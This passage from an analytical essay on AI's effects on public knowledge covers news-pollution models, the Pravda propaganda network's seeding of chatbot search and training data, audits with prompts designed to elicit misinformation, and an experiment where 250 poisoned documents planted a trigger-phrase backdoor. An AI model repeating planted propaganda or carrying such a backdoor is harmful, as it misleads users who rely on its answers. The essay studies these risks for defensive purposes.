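When this is negative, there are no lies, which means publishers lie only if ω and θ add up to less than 1. If 60% of readers can spot lies and a lie takes half as much to produce as the truth, the total is 1.1 and nobody lies. With σ at 0.5, the value in the paper's graphs, lies make up 59% of new material if AI reduces the share of readers who can spot them to 30%, and 86% if the share falls to 20%.

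Those shares seem too high for real news. Publishers in the model have no subscribers and no reputation to lose, and a reader who spots one lie doesn't avoid the publisher afterwards. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet mention a field experiment in which concern about AI-made misinformation increased demand for the most trusted sources.

The formula does not include λ, so taking visits from publishers reduces the amount of news but not the proportion of it that is true. When false news becomes cheaper to produce, the proportion that is false rises. Exploitation and pollution therefore do different kinds of damage here, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

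### Caps, taxes and payments

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random errors to it. If knowledge has fallen too low, they would first ban the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. This policy would work less well in practice than their analysis suggests. They judge it by average welfare over an unlimited future, so a ban of any finite length counts as harmless. The policy also works only if people still know enough to recover without help.

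A cap would also be hard to introduce. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that no developer gains from making its own product worse, and that countries leading in AI have little interest in an international limit. Individual professions could set their own rules, as some already do for the advice their members give. But a deliberately wrong medical answer would be hard to justify to the patient who received it.

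Paying people to learn and share would address the problem more directly. With the 99.5% AI, if a payment brought effort back to 0.1, about half its level without AI, people would be right about both facts 92% of the time. Their payoff after effort would be 0.91, compared with 0.82 under the best possible cap, because they would keep both the accurate advice and the general knowledge. The payments would be only about 0.01 per person.

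Knowing what to pay for is difficult. Nobody can observe how hard someone has tried to learn, and paying for each post would reward posts that a chatbot wrote. Curl's rewards for bug reports had this problem. Paying only for checked contributions would help, but checking takes time from people who are already short of it. Kallel and El Louadi suggest other rewards, such as public credit for validated additions, or free access to AI for people who contribute data or corrections. Access to AI might suit a site like Stack Overflow, where users could earn it by correcting bad answers.

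Pooling existing human knowledge more effectively is the only measure that helps in every version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model. In the example, making pooling ten times as effective raises the payoff with the 99.5% AI from 0.53 to 0.80. The benefit is limited, because the level of accuracy at which AI starts to do harm rises only with the logarithm of the pooling's effectiveness. But a country, a university or a profession can pay for an open archive or a well-run forum without anyone else's agreement.

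For news, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet name accountability for false content, moderation, intellectual property and competition as the areas where policy matters, but they don't work out particular policies. Judging by their equations, the loss from a high λ would disappear if AI companies paid publishers as much for a summary as a visit would have earned. Such payments would support false news too, though, unless they went only to publishers who met some standard. Liability for falsehoods would make lies more expensive. By the same equations, if 60% of readers could spot lies, they would stop being profitable once they cost at least 40% as much to produce as the truth.

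Competition between AI companies could help or harm publishers. A single AI company would have some reason to leave publishers enough visits to survive, because it would need their news in the future. Several competing companies might each take what they could, as Hardin's herdsmen did. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet raise this possibility without modelling it. It is an argument for monopoly, but a rule that made every company pay would achieve the same thing without one.

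Neither model includes a tax. A tax on AI answers could pay for contributions to public knowledge and would discourage some use of AI, but unlike a cap, it would leave accurate advice available to those who needed it most. A September 2025 preprint on information pollution proposes combining taxes, duties for platforms, and labels that show where content came from. It demonstrates the gains only in simulation.

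## False and machine-written pages that AI systems read back

False news also reaches people who never visit the site that published it, because AI systems read the page and repeat its claims. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web while answering a question and bases its answer on the pages it finds. In training, a developer builds the next model from billions of collected pages. A false page can affect retrieval as soon as a search engine lists it, but a developer can block the site. The page takes much longer to affect a model through training, and its effects are then harder to undo.

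### A news network with almost no readers

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that automatically republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, and write nothing of their own. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network began in April 2022, and that the French agency Viginum traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

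The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate comes from a sample that left out some of the busiest sites. The project counted 182 domains and subdomains, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis by the broadcaster NDR, which found that the German site published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

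Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network probably writes for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). That is plausible, but low readership would also fit a network that exists mainly to impress its funders. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

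### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on misinformation, published the first large test in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, giving each chatbot three prompts per claim. The first was a neutral question about the claim, the second was a request for details that treated the claim as true, and the third was an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.6% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%.

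Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit on 22 April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, in four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. They adapted five questions from NewsGuard's report, wrote three about widely debunked claims, and based five on obscure details that only Pravda sites had covered. Just 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

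| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The audits differ far more on how often chatbots repeated falsehoods than on how often they linked to Pravda. The prompts and the scoring probably explain much of the larger gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written to elicit misinformation, and another third treated the false claim as fact. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (he did not), six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. The academic audit asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers linked to Pravda (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*).

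NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and merely urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. NewsGuard's figure is therefore closer to how often a chatbot can be led into repeating a false claim, while the figure from Alyukov and colleagues is closer to how often it does so when someone simply asks. The best comparison would have been with NewsGuard's results for neutral prompts, which it did not publish separately.

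Neither audit shows that Pravda caused most of the false answers. NewsGuard's percentages imply that 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a Pravda article. At least 95 of the false answers therefore had no such link, though two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In the academic audit, only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, yet nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. The network copies claims from other sites, so a chatbot can easily find them elsewhere.

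### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds mostly unreliable pages. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were responses to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none were responses to the three about widely debunked claims. If the network had corrupted the chatbots more generally, links should have appeared in answers to those three questions as well.

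This is good evidence about where the pollution gets through, but weaker evidence about whether anyone intended it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but argue that Pravda doesn't seem to, because it republishes everything regardless of what Western media cover. Such a network will still fill many voids without targeting them. An invented event also creates its own void, since reliable outlets seldom report that something did not happen.

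The audits support different remedies, though. If the problem is manipulation, developers should find and block the sites responsible. If it is missing coverage, somebody has to write the articles, which becomes less likely if AI summaries take away the visits that pay for reporting.

### Tests from 2026

Later results vary as widely as the first two, mostly depending on which questions the testers chose. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concludes that the chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In NDR's test, chatbots cited Pravda for two of 30 queries.

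The British think tank Demos tested AI models on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet that poses as a human rights group, according to Euronews (2026). Of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6% supported or amplified the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that another 31% used the claims without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

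GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, found much higher rates in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), but it asked only about known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source and doubted it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

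One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported the capture, but GDI says it did not happen. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers, ranging from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Someone who asks once can't tell which kind of answer they have received.

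The language of a question may also affect whether a model repeats propaganda. According to 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*, an audit by the Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome found that Western models were mostly accurate, but that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its answers in Russian and in none in English or Ukrainian. The audit covered 126 answers from six models in three languages, or seven per model in each language, so the 29% represents two answers.

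None of these tests shows how often ordinary users receive false claims, because the testers chose the questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask. Even a 70% rate of false claims would do little harm if only one question in 100,000 fell into a data void, though the few people affected might have nowhere else to look.

### Blocking the sites

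GDI tested a remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion and for only one with it. But the exclusion made no clear difference to how many answers agreed with the claim (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier evidence that the same claims are available from many places.

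NewsGuard had foreseen this and noted that the network keeps adding domains. It reports that two of its datasets "completely eliminated" false answers in an experiment with claims from Russian influence operations. NewsGuard sells these datasets. It presumably already had the tested claims on file, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the datasets work against claims that nobody has catalogued yet.

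### Propaganda in training data

Common Crawl, a public archive that gathers roughly two billion pages a month, supplies much of the text used to train AI models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages that helps crawlers copy them. Wikimedia's engineers were struggling to limit crawlers at the time, but people who run propaganda sites have reason to welcome them.

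Developers filter archived text before training on it, so a page in the archive may not reach a model. DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorized particular articles by giving it their openings and checking whether it continued them word for word. The model reproduced an article from the Russian broadcaster RT that claimed there were US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not run a useful test on the Pravda network because Llama's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

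DFRLab goes further than its evidence when it concludes that such material has already compromised training data and will almost certainly skew future answers. A model may be able to reproduce an article and still classify its claims as false. The 40,000 Pravda pages also make up no more than one in 50,000 of the pages in a single monthly crawl.

DFRLab supports its warning with an experiment that Anthropic ran with AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. They reported in October 2025 that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a rare trigger phrase appeared. No other text in the training data used the phrase, whereas a false claim about a well-known war would appear alongside thousands of accurate articles. The experiment is therefore a better guide to obscure claims, so data voids could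 matter in training as well as in retrieval.

### How a model can lose variety

Machine-written text could also damage later models even when nobody is lying. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. This loss can be calculated exactly for a very simple model, the normal distribution (the bell curve), which has only a mean and a variance.

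We start with a population whose variance is σ², draw M samples, and fit a new distribution to them. Its mean is the samples' average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that mean. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, the one that makes the observed samples most probable. We then discard the samples, draw M new ones from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat.

The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small. The samples' average always lies in the middle of the samples, so they are closer to it than to the true mean. The expected shortfall is σ²/M, so each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/M:

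expected variance after n rounds = σ² × (1 − 1/M)^n

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, leaving 37% of the original after 100 rounds.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M would keep the expected variance constant, but most runs would still lose variance. Random errors would accumulate because each round starts from the previous round's estimate, including its error. After 100 rounds, a typical run would have about 36% of its original variance left with the correction, compared with about 13% without it. A few runs with very large variances would keep the corrected average up.

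Rare content disappears first. Something that occurs in 1% of texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the model got only slightly worse.

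### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

The bell-curve example discards the old samples after each round. If each round instead adds its 100 new samples to all the earlier ones and fits the whole collection, the new samples make up only 1/k of the data in round k. By the same kind of calculation, the expected variance then shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/(100 × k²). This factor approaches 1 so quickly that the variance almost stops shrinking.

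| Rounds | Variance left if old samples are discarded | Variance left if old samples are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

After 500 rounds, real samples make up only 0.2% of the collection, but they still protect it because they anchored the early rounds, and every later round builds on those.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied to Shumailov's team in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They proved that in linear regression, a standard method of prediction, the error keeps growing if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if the data accumulate. Their experiments with small language models and with image and molecule generators showed the same pattern.

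Accumulated machine text doesn't make a model better, though. In the bell-curve example, 50,000 samples contain no more information about the original population than the first 100 did. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may no longer improve the model. This is compatible with the finding of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors grow without limit from one generation to the next, because mixing in a biased source can prevent improvement without causing such growth.

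Real training looks more like adding new data to old than replacing the old data. Common Crawl keeps its old archives, and no developer would discard all human writing and train only on the last model's output. For reasons like these, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that the most alarming predictions of collapse depend on unrealistic conditions. They also found eight definitions of collapse in the literature, which helps explain why researchers seem to contradict one another.

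But developers can't train on everything, so a growing supply of machine text may crowd out some of the human text. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025). They let the data accumulate but trained each generation of models on a fixed-size sample, and the models gradually got worse. That condition is probably the closest of the three to real training, although developers also filter their data, as DFRLab's tests on Llama suggest. Filtering should help if it removes errors, but it could speed up the loss of variety if it keeps mostly ordinary phrasing.

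Old data also can't supply new facts. An AI developer who keeps every archived Stack Overflow answer has protection against model collapse, but those answers contain nothing about a programming tool released last month.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of the machine-written share of new pages run from a few per cent to about three-quarters, mainly because they count different things.

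In October 2025, the search-marketing firm Graphite reported that about half of new English-language articles had been mostly machine-written since late 2024. It had run a detector on 65,000 articles from Common Crawl. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed under 1% of test articles written by a newer model. Correcting for those error rates lowers an estimate of 50% only to about 48%. The real error rates may be higher, since people edit machine text before they publish it. Many newspapers also block Common Crawl, so the sample may underrepresent their articles.

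Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, checked 900,000 new English-language web pages from April 2025. It found some machine-written text on 74% of them, but classed only 2.5% as entirely machine-written. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower figure for US newspapers, where about 9% of articles are partly or fully machine-written.

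These figures are at least a year old, and the share may well have risen since. They also overstate how much machine-written text AI systems take in. Graphite found that only about 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's results were machine-written, so AI systems that search the web retrieve a smaller share of this text than a random sample of pages would contain. In training data, older pages dilute the share. If a developer used ten years of crawls with the same number of pages from each year, and machine-written pages made up half of the last two years and none of the earlier ones, the overall share would be 10%.

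Machine-written text is also not the same as pollution. The Pravda network pollutes largely by copying material that people wrote.

### Agents that learn from what agents write

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, expect AI agents to add a great deal to the information they learn from. In their example, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other agents read the report and spread the story. Agents that can trade might help make the story come true by selling the company's shares.

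Another concern is that agents could produce what look like several independent sources. Suppose three sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they worked separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 10%, and a reader who treats them as independent will underestimate it by a factor of 100. The Pravda network's many domains have this effect whether or not its operators planned it.

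Marchal and colleagues forecast such loops but do not measure how often they occur. Small-scale examples include the false entries that agents copied from their shared memory and the invented references that appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. How far loops spread on the open web will depend on how often agents check claims against something other than another agent's text. Marchal and colleagues also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which agents check facts on a large scale and keep reference works up to date.

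### Provenance records

Marchal and colleagues want information to carry a provenance record showing who or what produced it, from which sources and with whose permission. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID, which are hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, provide only a small part of this record. They can't identify machine-written material that carries no mark, and they don't show whether marked material is true.

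The proposal would also give each agent a credential that nobody can forge, naming its developer or owner and the model it runs on. Each contributor to a document would add a cryptographic signature, so that readers could trace the contributions back to the first. When one agent asked another for information, both would log the question, the answer and the sources behind it. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine their logs.

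Such records would fix the counting problem, since a reader could see that three reports came from one post. When someone finds a false claim, the records would also show which later documents depend on it and may need correcting. Developers could use them to separate human-written from machine-written text in training data, although a missing record wouldn't prove that a person wrote something.

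A signature proves where a statement came from, but not that it is true. Claude's answer about Volnoye correctly traced the claim to the Russian defence ministry, but it helped the reader only because it included both that source and doubts about the claim. A record of a claim's origin doesn't help readers if the chatbot leaves it out of the answer, and in the Demos test almost a third of the answers used a propaganda outlet's claims without mentioning where they came from.

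People who want to mislead have little reason to sign their work unless search engines and chatbots rank unsigned pages lower. That rule would also demote honest pages whose authors can't or won't sign, including people who would be in danger if their government identified them. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the records could be used for surveillance and that logging so many exchanges would be hard. Somebody would also have to read the logs. A third agent appointed to settle disputes may share the blind spots of the first two if all three were trained on similar data.

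They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-checked scientific, historical and cultural material kept by libraries, universities and similar bodies. These would guard against model collapse, because developers would always have clean human data to include in training. The sanctuaries would help much less in a data void. A library with an accurate history of Ukraine won't have a record of who controlled one village last August unless somebody investigated.
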